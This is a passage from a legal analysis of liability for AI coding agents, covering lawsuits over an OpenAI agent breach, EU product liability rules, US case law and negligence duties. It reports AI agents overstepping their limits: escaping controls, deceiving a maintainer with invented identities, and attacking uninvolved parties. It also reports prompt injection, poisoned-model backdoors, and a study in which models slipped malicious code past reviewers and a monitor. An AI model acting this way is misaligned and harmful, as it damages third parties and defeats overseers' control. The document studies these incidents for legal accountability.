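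State officials were the first to act. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reported on 3 August that 15 Republican attorneys general had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to keep the evidence. Their demand covered notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August, Alabama opened a formal investigation and issued a subpoena under its consumer-protection laws.

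These demands matter because OpenAI may have had no duty to report the breach. California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to mass deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is at best arguable that the breach met that test. A future claimant might therefore have to rely on whatever the company chose to publish.

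On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit over the breach itself that tests attribution. LASST mainly claims that OpenAI violated California's computer-crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access one. It also alleges that OpenAI introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for code such as viruses. To preempt the defence that the agents were responsible, LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code. Since January 2026, that section has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

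That section removes a defence, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Its best evidence of this is probably the restart on 7 July. LASST does not own the computers, so it must also show an injury of its own. It relies on the dozens of hours that its staff diverted to briefing officials and the public. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one might succeed. LASST wants court orders, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

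California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair business practices, including misleading assurances about safety, and for public nuisance, meaning an activity that endangers the community at large. Neither claim requires the state to prove that anyone meant to hack Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the breach to OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

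California wants a judge to change OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. Neither case appears to have led to a settlement or a ruling on the merits. Even complete victories would not compensate a victim for damage, so for the running example, both suits are more useful as tests of how judges treat an agent's acts than as a way to recover the $10 million.

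### A new offence for companies

Slabe, a researcher who previously worked on workplace-manslaughter offences in Australia, proposes a new offence that would punish a company for failing to prevent harm, rather than trying to fit AI conduct into existing crimes. American law holds a company criminally responsible for what its employees do in their work, and English law for what its senior managers do, but both require a human with a guilty mind.

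Under Slabe's proposal, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so OpenAI's tests would count. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The proposal is modelled on a British offence from 2023, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe's version goes further because it doesn't require anyone to have committed an underlying crime.

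This offence is attractive because a trial would examine the company's safeguards, which the company knows more about than any prosecutor. Slabe acknowledges that it is in substance a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. Reversing the burden is a serious step when the result can be a criminal conviction, and a company that had been careful but kept poor records could be found guilty. Slabe still prefers it to strict criminal liability, which would convict careful companies along with careless ones. Slabe does not expect many convictions, since the purpose is to change how companies behave beforehand.

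The proposed offence has two drafting problems when applied to malicious code in shared software. First, Hugging Face's financial losses seem to have been limited, so a high loss threshold could exclude the incident that prompted the proposal. Second, if a defendant must have both developed and deployed the system, the offence would not cover a company that runs an agent on another firm's model, as Cline did when it let Anthropic's Claude Code read strangers' bug reports. A legislature could replace "and" with "or", but the offence would then also cover model providers that had no say in how a customer used their model.

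### If the maintainer had merged the AISI agent's change

The UK's AI Security Institute ran the agent that tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and Anthropic had trained the agent's model. Suppose the maintainer had believed the agent's invented identities were real and merged the change, and the code had compromised thousands of computers.

Very probably, no one would be guilty of a crime. The institute is British, so a prosecutor would look first to the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 3 is broader than the main American offence because recklessness about impairing a computer is enough. But the offender must also know at the time that the act is unauthorized, and the institute's staff learned of the unsanctioned activity only three days after it began. Ordinary criminal statutes also do not usually bind British government bodies. Read literally, Slabe's offence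 would cover neither the institute, which deployed the model but did not develop it, nor Anthropic, which developed the model but did not run the test.

In a civil claim, the act is attributable to the institute whether the test is who used the tool, who gave the agent its task or who controlled the conditions. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. A claimant would need to prove only that the institute's staff had taken too little care, not that an AI can intend anything.

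The case against Anthropic is weaker. The company trained a model that deceived a stranger without being asked to, and a claimant could point out that most other models in the exercise took no unauthorized action. But that comparison does not show that Anthropic could have prevented the behaviour, and the institute had switched off Anthropic's safeguards for the test. Treating a provider as a wrongdoer merely for supplying a model for such a test would also give providers good reason to refuse outside testing.

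The institute would reply that it was doing useful public work and could not have expected an agent to attack a project unconnected with the exercise. A court might have accepted that argument before July. But the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents, also tested without their usual filters, had attacked an uninvolved company. The institute did not monitor its agents as they worked, though that disclosure had given it reason to.

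## Whether an assistant or the code it writes is a defective product

A product liability claimant has to identify a product and show that a defect in it caused the harm. The claimant does not have to prove a guilty mind or, in the EU, carelessness. With a coding assistant, it is not obvious whether the product is the assistant, the code it writes, or the finished software that a downstream company sells with that code inside.

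### The new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive on defective products and applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date in May, because the original text had set it one day later. Only individuals can claim compensation, and the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost private data, so it could help the 2,000 consumers in the running example but not the forty companies.

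The old rules continue to govern products already on the market, apparently including every popular coding assistant, unless an update substantially modifies them. Vendors update assistants constantly, and a substantial modification creates a new product on the day the update arrives. Unless safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the danger or changes its nature. Turning an autocomplete tool into an agent that runs commands would probably qualify. Swapping one model for a slightly better one might not, and the vendor could then argue that the 1985 rules, which do not mention software, still apply.

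National parliaments have until 9 December to turn the directive into domestic law, and many will be late. In about August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 member states, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Germany has since passed its law, published in the official gazette on 27 October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. Northern Ireland is outside the EU but has the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

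A directive binds states, not private companies, so a consumer in a country that has missed the deadline cannot rely on it against a tool vendor. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive where the wording permits. They might accept that software is a "movable", the term in the 1985 rules, but they could hardly add compensation for lost data. The consumer could also sue the state for failing to act, but that would be slow for a $500 claim.

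No other EU-wide AI liability law is pending. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the European Commission formally withdrew its proposal for one in October 2025, after concluding that Parliament and the Council would not agree on it.

### Tool or service

The directive lists software as a product. Its recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, guide courts but do not bind them. Under recital 13, software is a product whether it is stored on a customer's device or runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A coding assistant therefore seems to be a product.

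Services themselves remain outside the directive, so a vendor might argue that an agent that takes a task and returns finished work resembles a freelance programmer more than a tool. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a report by a group of law professors, tentatively proposes asking who primarily uses the software. Under this test, software is a product if the provider makes it available as a tool for customers, but the customer is buying a service if the provider uses the software to deliver something else. A developer who types requests into a code editor is plainly using a tool. The answer is less clear for an agent that works unattended on the vendor's servers and sends back a pull request.

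Even then, the vendor might be liable. In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to a defective fluid that one hospital had made and another hospital under the same public owner had used in treatment. The European Law Institute suggests that, by analogy, a company that builds software to provide a service could be liable as the manufacturer of that software. The institute leaves open whether the analogy holds when software and service are closely interwoven, as they are in a coding agent.

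A claimant could also point to the program on the developer's own computer. An editor extension is clearly software. If it cannot work without a model on the vendor's servers, that model is probably a "related service", which the directive treats as a component of the product.

### Source code and the horseradish case

The end of recital 13 poses a harder problem. Under it, information is not a product, so product liability should not apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books or "the mere source code of software". Source code, the program text that programmers write and read, is most of what a coding assistant produces. A vendor could therefore argue that its assistant worked and that the harm came from source code, which is not a product.

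In *Krone*, the leading case on harmful information, an Austrian newspaper column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the newspaper was not a defective product. The advice was a service, and the newspaper was only its medium. Because the advice did not concern the newspaper's presentation or use, it was not one of the newspaper's inherent characteristics. The reader could still try a claim based on fault.

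Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, expected AI companies to invoke *Krone* on the ground that a model's output is information. The argument fits when a developer reads a suggestion and pastes it in, because the developer has in effect received advice about another item (a package) and chosen to follow it, as the reader in *Krone* chose to apply the horseradish.

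An assistant's suggestions result from its own operation, whereas the newspaper in *Krone* would have been just as sound with any other column in it. How an assistant chooses packages is about as inherent a characteristic as software can have. KI-Codex, a blog, treats an AI system's output as a possible symptom of defective software, even if the output is not itself a product. The Court of Justice of the European Union also decided *VI v KRONE* (2021) under the old definition of a product, which covered movables and electricity and did not mention programs that generate text. Treating bad suggestions as a possible sign of a defective assistant therefore seems the better reading, but no ruling from the court confirms it.

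Even if *Krone* does not bar a claim over a suggestion that a developer pasted, the claimant must still address the developer's decision to use it. The European Law Institute identifies causation as a potential hurdle where output merely prompted a person to act.

*Krone* gives the vendor little help when an agent chooses a package and installs it, because nobody receives advice. If the package then deletes the developer's family photographs, the damage follows from commands that the assistant ran, and recital 13 treats software as a product partly because it can cause damage "through its execution".

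The difference between pasted code and an agent's actions is less clear for the consumers in the running example. Even if an agent picked the package, the change reached the library as text in a pull request, which a developer and a maintainer had the chance to read. The vendor can argue that the consumers were harmed by that text and by other people's decisions to publish it. This argument weakens as human review disappears, because if nobody reads a merge, it is hard to say that a reader acted on information.

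The phrase "mere source code" also needs a narrow reading. Developers usually distribute JavaScript and Python programs as source code, which a computer runs more or less directly. If the exclusion covered all source code, a company could avoid the directive by changing the programming language. It makes more sense to apply the exclusion to code supplied for reading, such as a listing in a textbook, and to treat the same code as software once someone supplies it to be run.

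Recital 16 expressly treats digital manufacturing files, such as the design file for a 3D-printed part, as products because they control machines that make physical things. A vendor could reasonably reply that legislators would have written a similar exception for source code that controls a computer if they had wanted one. But they had already made software a product, so they may have seen no need for it.

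Consumers still have their simplest claim, which is against the downstream company that sold them software containing the library. That software is clearly a product, and its manufacturer is liable for a defective component it chose to build in, even if the component came from volunteers whom the directive exempts.

### American courts on books, charts and chatbots

American product liability is state law, so there is no single definition of a product. The main reference is the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges. Its 1998 volume defines a product as tangible personal property but lets courts extend the rules to other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. According to the European Law Institute, courts no longer rule out treating software as a product.

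The classic decision against treating information as a product is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate mushrooms they had picked, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher. It distinguished the physical book, which had no defect, from the ideas in it, and worried that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from sharing them. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

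The *Winter* court also discussed earlier cases that had treated aeronautical charts as products after pilots relied on inaccurate ones and crashed. It explained that a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass than a book about how to use one, and suggested that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might belong in the same category. Code is more like a chart than a book. Programmers do read it, but a computer executes its instructions without evaluating them, and the person harmed by malicious code has usually never seen it.

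In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida applied this distinction to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion app. The judge refused to dismiss most of her claims, treating the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of effective age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

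Under that approach, a claimant should challenge the assistant's design rather than a line of code it wrote. The claimant would argue that the agent installed unfamiliar packages without checking their age or ran commands without asking. A claim that the assistant "gave bad code" is closer to the claim over the mushroom book, although a court might instead compare the code to the charts.

Cases about social media support the same conclusion. In 2023, a federal judge in California overseeing a large group of suits examined the platforms feature by feature instead of deciding whether a whole platform was a product. More recently, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in *K.G.M.* on claims of defective or negligent design and failure to warn. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, before a San Francisco court, parents allege that coaching by ChatGPT led to their son's suicide. The European Law Institute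 found in June 2026 that few cases of this kind had reached a final appeal and that many had settled.

These precedents are useful but not closely analogous to cases about coding assistants. They involve injury or death, often of children, and a judge may be less willing to read "product" broadly for a company with broken servers. The American Law Institute is drafting principles on AI liability that address the line between product and service, and a Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products.

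### What makes a product defective

Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what the victim believed, or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, the product's ability to learn, the effect of other products used with it, and the needs of its intended users. Safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements count too, so a security vulnerability can be a defect. A product does not become defective merely because a better one is launched.

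American law distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a crack in a bottle. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so it affects every unit. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. Strict liability still applies mainly to manufacturing defects, for which the maker is liable even if it took every possible precaution.

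Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, from the 1965 Restatement, a product is defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which the 1998 Restatement adopted, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. California allows either test, but its courts reserve the consumer-expectation test for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Under its risk-utility test, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks.

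An assistant open to prompt injection is a good test of these definitions. One example is an agent that reads a stranger's bug report and, without asking the developer, follows a hidden instruction to install a package. People can reasonably expect a tool not to follow strangers' instructions. Reading bug reports is normal use, so the danger is foreseeable. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Article 13 also rules out reducing the vendor's liability merely because a third party, here the stranger, contributed to the damage.

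The vendor's best answer is that every assistant on the market has this weakness, no known method fixes it, and nobody is entitled to expect a level of safety that no vendor can provide. Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor in Swansea whom Bertuzzi interviewed, doubted that anyone could say how much safety people should expect from a program that learns by itself.

That answer is stronger for the model than for the agent around it. A vendor can't yet stop a model from being fooled, but it can limit what a fooled model can do, for example by blocking installation or asking for approval after the agent has read outside text. The EU test concerns what people are entitled to expect, so an industry cannot lower the standard by making an unsafe practice common. An agent that by default reads outside text and runs commands without restriction is probably defective, while an autocomplete tool that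 occasionally makes a strange suggestion probably is not.

American judges would likely reach a similar result under the risk-utility test, though they would pay more attention to the drawbacks of a safer design. Approval prompts interrupt work, and developers who see too many start clicking through them, so this alternative design is less effective and less useful than it sounds. The claimant would need an expert to show that a limited set of prompts, or a closed test environment, would have prevented this attack without unreasonable burden. A California judge might well consider an agent's workings too technical for the consumer-expectation test, which looks simpler because jurors can understand that a tool should not follow strangers' instructions.

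The missing check behind Plugin4Shell, the flaw in pinned plugins, is an easier case. The alternative design needed only a single line of code, which would have cost almost nothing and taken nothing away from the product. An agent without that check would probably be defective under any legal test.

### Warnings, tampered releases and undiscoverable flaws

Vendors often warn that AI can make mistakes and that developers should review its output. In the EU, such a warning affects how safe people may expect the product to be, but under recital 31 it cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A reminder to review suggestions is reasonable for an autocomplete tool, which leaves the decision to the developer, but it carries little weight for an agent sold on the promise that nobody needs to watch it. The consumers in the running example never saw the warning and could not have acted on it.

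American authorities disagree on whether a warning can keep a product from being defective. Under the 1965 Restatement, a seller may assume that users will read and follow a warning, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective. The 1998 Restatement rejects that approach where the maker could reasonably have adopted a safer design. A vendor relying on a warning would therefore much prefer to defend itself in a state that still follows the older rule.

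A vendor may also blame a criminal who tampered with its release. Recital 49 exempts a company that proves someone else "caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against their will". The wording suggests theft from a factory and does not mention tampering. The corresponding article exempts a manufacturer that proves it did not place the product on the market.

The two real incidents fall on different sides of that rule. An intruder used Cline's credential to publish a version of the assistant that Cline had never approved, so Cline could argue that it did not place that version on the market. In the Amazon Q case, the intruder altered the public repository, but Amazon itself then issued the release. Amazon did not know what the release contained, but it did mean to publish it, and strict liability does not require knowledge. American law would probably treat Amazon's altered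 release as a manufacturing defect, since it departed from the intended design before it left the company. (Amazon's malicious prompt could not run, so these are hypothetical claims.)

This result is odd, because both companies had mismanaged a credential but only one has a good defence. A claimant against Cline could try to get around that defence by arguing that the previous, genuine version, which was certainly Cline's product, was defective because its update channel was insecure. It is an open question whether how a vendor publishes updates is part of the product's safety, but the directive's emphasis on updates within the manufacturer's control favours the claimant.

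In the running example, the defence fails completely because the criminal tampered with a package, not with the assistant, which the vendor released as intended.

Under the remaining defence, described in recital 52, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after the sale, knowledge that emerges during that period also counts. This seriously limits the defence for vendors that update their assistants every week.

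This defence is nearly useless for prompt injection, which researchers have discussed publicly under that name since September 2022. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so it doesn't help a vendor that the problem still has no complete solution. The lack of a solution is relevant earlier, when the court decides what safety people may expect. Made-up package names have also been too well known for the defence to work, at least since Spracklen and colleagues published their measurements.

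A vendor can best argue that a defect was undetectable when a backdoor comes from poisoned training data, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. This defence may still fail, since poisoning is a known risk and only the particular backdoor is hidden. In 1995 Germany's highest civil court rejected a similar defence in a case about an exploding mineral-water bottle with a hairline crack. It reasoned that the danger of such cracks was well known, even if no inspection could have found that one. A court that followed this reasoning would hold the vendor liable for an undetectable backdoor.

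The defence also varies by country, because the directive lets member states remove it. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A vendor could therefore raise the defence against a German consumer but not against a Finnish consumer with the same loss.

### When the model provider is a component manufacturer

A company that sells an assistant under its own name is a manufacturer even if another company built it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI agents. The vendor therefore cannot turn consumers away by referring them to the firm that trained the model.

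The consumers may be able to sue that firm too. The European Union's directive makes the manufacturer of a component liable on two conditions. The product's manufacturer must have integrated or connected the component, or agreed to this, and a defect in the component must have made the whole product defective. A model that a vendor licenses and builds into its assistant meets the first condition. A model that GitHub offers in a Copilot menu most likely does too, because GitHub presents it as part of the product.

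If a developer instead connects a model of their own choice to an assistant that merely has a setting for it, the vendor would have a good argument that the model is not its responsibility. Under recital 18, neither making a connection technically possible nor recommending a brand amounts to consent. The consumers could still pursue the model provider if the model is a product in its own right, which a model sold through a paid online service should be. If the provider released the model free and outside any commercial activity, the open-source exemption would protect the provider.

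Unlike the tool vendor, a model provider has a defence if the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to the vendor's instructions. This defence is strong in a prompt-injection case, because a model that misreads a bug report is harmless until it has permission to run commands, and the vendor decides whether to grant that permission. The defence fails for a backdoor from poisoned training data, since the flaw is in the model and even a sensibly designed assistant might not have contained it. Made-up package names fall in between, because the model produces them but the vendor could have caught many by checking the registry record.

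The provider might also argue that the vendor introduced the problem by retraining the model. Bertuzzi points out that the provider would have to show that this happened outside its control, and that a model still receiving the provider's updates is within its control. Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce objected to Bertuzzi that this idea of control ignores how software works, because customers use and develop it in ways its maker does not choose. The objection has some force when a vendor has downloaded the model and altered it on its own computers, but much less when the provider runs the model on its own servers and can change it overnight.

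American law applies a similar test. A component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and the integration caused the defect. In *Garcia*, the judge let a claim of this kind proceed against Google, on allegations that Google had helped build its models into Character.AI. A provider that merely sells access to a general-purpose model has done less than Google allegedly did. If the provider's engineers help a vendor decide which commands the agent may run without asking, a claimant has some basis for arguing that the provider took a substantial part in the integration.

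## Reasonable care by tool vendors, developers and companies that reuse code

The forty companies in the running example cannot use the EU's product liability rules, which protect only individuals. Their main alternative is to sue for negligence, which first requires showing that a defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it. Each EU country has its own negligence law, but the questions are much the same.

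### The duty of care to strangers

In the nineteenth century, a careless manufacturer was usually liable only to its own customers. *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a New York decision that other states gradually followed, changed this. Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer and was injured when a wooden wheel collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the flaw. The court held that a manufacturer must take care if its product would be dangerous when badly made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. Shared code reaches its users in much the same way, though bad code seldom causes physical injury.

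American courts now generally require anyone whose conduct creates a risk of injury or property damage to take reasonable care, with exceptions for policy reasons. English courts reason from earlier cases and, where none is close, ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties had a close enough connection, and whether a duty would be fair. The claimants should be able to show foreseeability easily, since a vendor knows that its customers work on shared code, and a developer who submits a change to a popular library expects strangers to install it. A bigger obstacle is that courts seldom recognise a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, so the forty companies' claims could fail even if the defendants were careless.

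A vendor might also argue that it has no duty to protect people from a criminal it has never met. That rule protects bystanders, but it often doesn't extend to someone who gave the criminal the opportunity. In 1948 an English court held a decorator liable for jewellery stolen from a client's house because he had gone out and left the front door unlocked. A vendor whose agent downloads and runs a stranger's package is in a similar position, although the decorator had a contract with his victim, which the vendor may not have.

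### Custom, written standards and professional care

Courts decide whether a defendant took reasonable care by considering how likely and serious the harm was and how burdensome a precaution would have been. They also treat the usual practice in the defendant's business as evidence, but it doesn't settle the question.

The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Working radios would have warned them of the weather, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Plugin4Shell is a close modern parallel, because none of the four vendors could defend the missing check by arguing that the other three had also omitted it.

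In many American states, violating a safety statute is itself a breach of duty if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A voluntary standard, like custom, is only evidence of what careful people do.

Doctors and lawyers face a different test, which Choi explains in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* (Communications of the ACM). Courts judge them by the custom of their profession, and a jury may not substitute its own view of what was reasonable. Professional status would mainly give programmers more protection from being second-guessed by juries, although people often assume it would mean stricter duties.

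American courts have generally refused to treat programmers as professionals. In the leading case, *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), a federal judge listed the marks of a profession, including extensive formal training, a licence to practise, a code of ethics stricter than market standards, and a system for disciplining members. Programmers don't need a licence, and no official body can bar them from working if they do it badly.

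Choi thinks this list reflects old ideas about class more than any legal need. He would ask whether bad outcomes are inevitable in the work, whether they result from real uncertainty in the field, and whether society depends on the work despite them. Software arguably meets these tests, since any complex program contains undetected faults. But Choi accepts that electricians and plumbers should get no such deference, because their best practices are fairly uniform. Looking up an unfamiliar package before installing it is much more like plumbing than surgery. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) draws a similar line for AI work in the longer term, with professional care where experts must exercise judgment and ordinary care where they can agree on a baseline.

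### Tool vendors

A careful vendor would at least have its agent check a package's age and history before installing it. The danger is publicly known. Degges of Snyk, a security firm, told Fortune (2025) that users face more risk from malicious packages when an agent installs them without being asked. The check will miss an attacker who builds up a package's reputation over time, but a vendor would find it hard to justify having no check at all.

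Vendors rely heavily on permission prompts, which make the agent stop and ask before a risky action. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. These percentages are rough, because the sample came from LinkedIn, referrals and a paid survey site, and people may misjudge their own habits. But they are high enough that a vendor should expect many users to approve actions without checking them closely.

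Prompts can still be useful. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes were less likely to approve destructive commands, which suggests that people do better when they have something concrete to examine. A vendor could keep prompts for a few dangerous actions and confine the agent so that it cannot take others. In more than half of the answers about what would justify greater autonomy, respondents to the same survey asked for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible.

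General warnings seem to help even less. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how much each person used agents. Awareness probably doesn't cause the lax review, but telling users that agents are risky isn't enough to make them review actions closely.

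A warning about a specific flaw is more useful than a general one because customers learn from it that they need to update. If an attacker had exploited Plugin4Shell against a Claude Code customer who had not updated, that customer could argue that a careful vendor would have mentioned the fix in its release notes. A vendor also has a harder time calling an attack unforeseeable once it has been demonstrated publicly. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (July 2026) covered a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN in which a repository that looked clean exposed Claude Code to prompt injection and credential theft.

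Secure defaults matter because users rarely ask for security. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them code with Google's Gemini CLI. None put a security requirement in the first prompt, even though some had just described the relevant danger in the interview. According to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), if the user does not supply the requirement, the code ships with the tool's default.

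A vendor could have its assistant review its own code for security before handing it over. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested a similar step by adding one request for a security review to the end of 38 saved Copilot sessions. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code allowed outdated encryption, but only 42% of those in which the program failed to check that it had reached the right server. In a second task, which involved access to a Google account, it overlooked several missing protections entirely. Copilot was running on GPT-4o, now an old model, so a current assistant may do better. The extra request takes little effort, so leaving it out is hard to justify, but it would not guarantee that the code is secure.

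### Developers

A developer who submits code to a shared project must take reasonable care, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Inexperience is no excuse. English law holds a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, and it would probably treat a vibe coder who cannot read the code the same way. Kemper considers manual review and testing necessary for all code, including code copied from elsewhere, before anyone relies on it.

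Reviewers are poor at catching deliberate sabotage. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, more than 100 people each worked for about five hours with one of four leading models from early 2026, and the model tried to slip malicious code into the project. Ninety-four percent of participants failed to detect it. The researchers attribute this to minimal code review, plausible cover stories and too much trust in the agent. In one version where a separate safety monitor warned participants, 56% still accepted the malicious code. Everyone worked with an AI, so the study cannot show whether they would have caught a human saboteur more often.

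In court, a developer would cite that 94% to argue that a reasonable person misses such code too. A claimant could answer that people missed it because they barely looked. The figure is more damaging to a vendor, since it undermines the common defence that a human will check the output.

People also overestimate the security of ordinary code. Mousavi and colleagues hired 44 professional freelancers to complete two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without, and told them that security would count. Copilot raised the success rate on the harder task from 45% to 91%. None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot, but most participants expressed confidence in their code. On the harder task, only two of the 22 who used Copilot and five of the 22 who did not recognised that their solution was insecure. The flaws were accidental rather than malicious, and Copilot was not clearly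 to blame. An earlier experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), found that people with an assistant were more likely to introduce flaws and to rate their insecure answers as secure.

Labelling code as AI-written may not make reviewers more careful. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. A note that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on ratings or the number of comments. A senior job title raised ratings, including those for security, so code that an agent submits under a senior developer's name may be reviewed too leniently.

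Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners and found a small effect in the other direction. The practitioners looked longer at code labelled as machine-written, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but scanned it no more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure how many faults people found, so the extra time may not have helped them find more.

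A good explanation can also persuade a reviewer. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between pairs of AI-written security fixes. Apart from correctness, participants favoured fixes with a clear explanation of what they did. Language models are very good at writing such explanations, whether or not the code is sound.

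It is not yet clear that another AI can do this review adequately. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot's review feature often missed serious flaws and commented mostly on style and typing errors. That result is more than a year old, and today's AI reviewers are probably better, but a developer who relied on one would still need evidence that it worked.

A court could reasonably expect a developer to read the change, understand roughly what it does, and look up each new package, but it could hardly demand that developers catch every hidden attack. With an agent, that review may come too late to protect the developer's own computer, but it can still protect everyone downstream.

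### Companies that reuse code

A company that builds a volunteer's library into its own product is in Buick's position in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* It chose a part that someone else made, and it is usually the last business with a chance to inspect that part. Nobody expects the company to read every open-source component it uses, but it can run automated scans, review the components with the most access more closely, and control when updates enter its systems.

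Waiting before installing new releases is an underrated precaution. The unauthorised release of Cline was available for about eight hours, so a company that installed only versions at least a day old would have avoided it. Some package managers have a setting that enforces such a delay. It also delays security fixes, so a careful company needs a way to install urgent ones sooner.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program. It is most useful after someone discovers a harmful component, because the company can quickly find out which of its products contain it. It does not reveal that a package is malicious. Kemper points out that engineers still have to verify the entries, and that a coding agent could generate plausible security documents with no basis in fact. Black Duck's audits also showed that SBOMs are often incomplete.

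### The Cyber Resilience Act as a written standard

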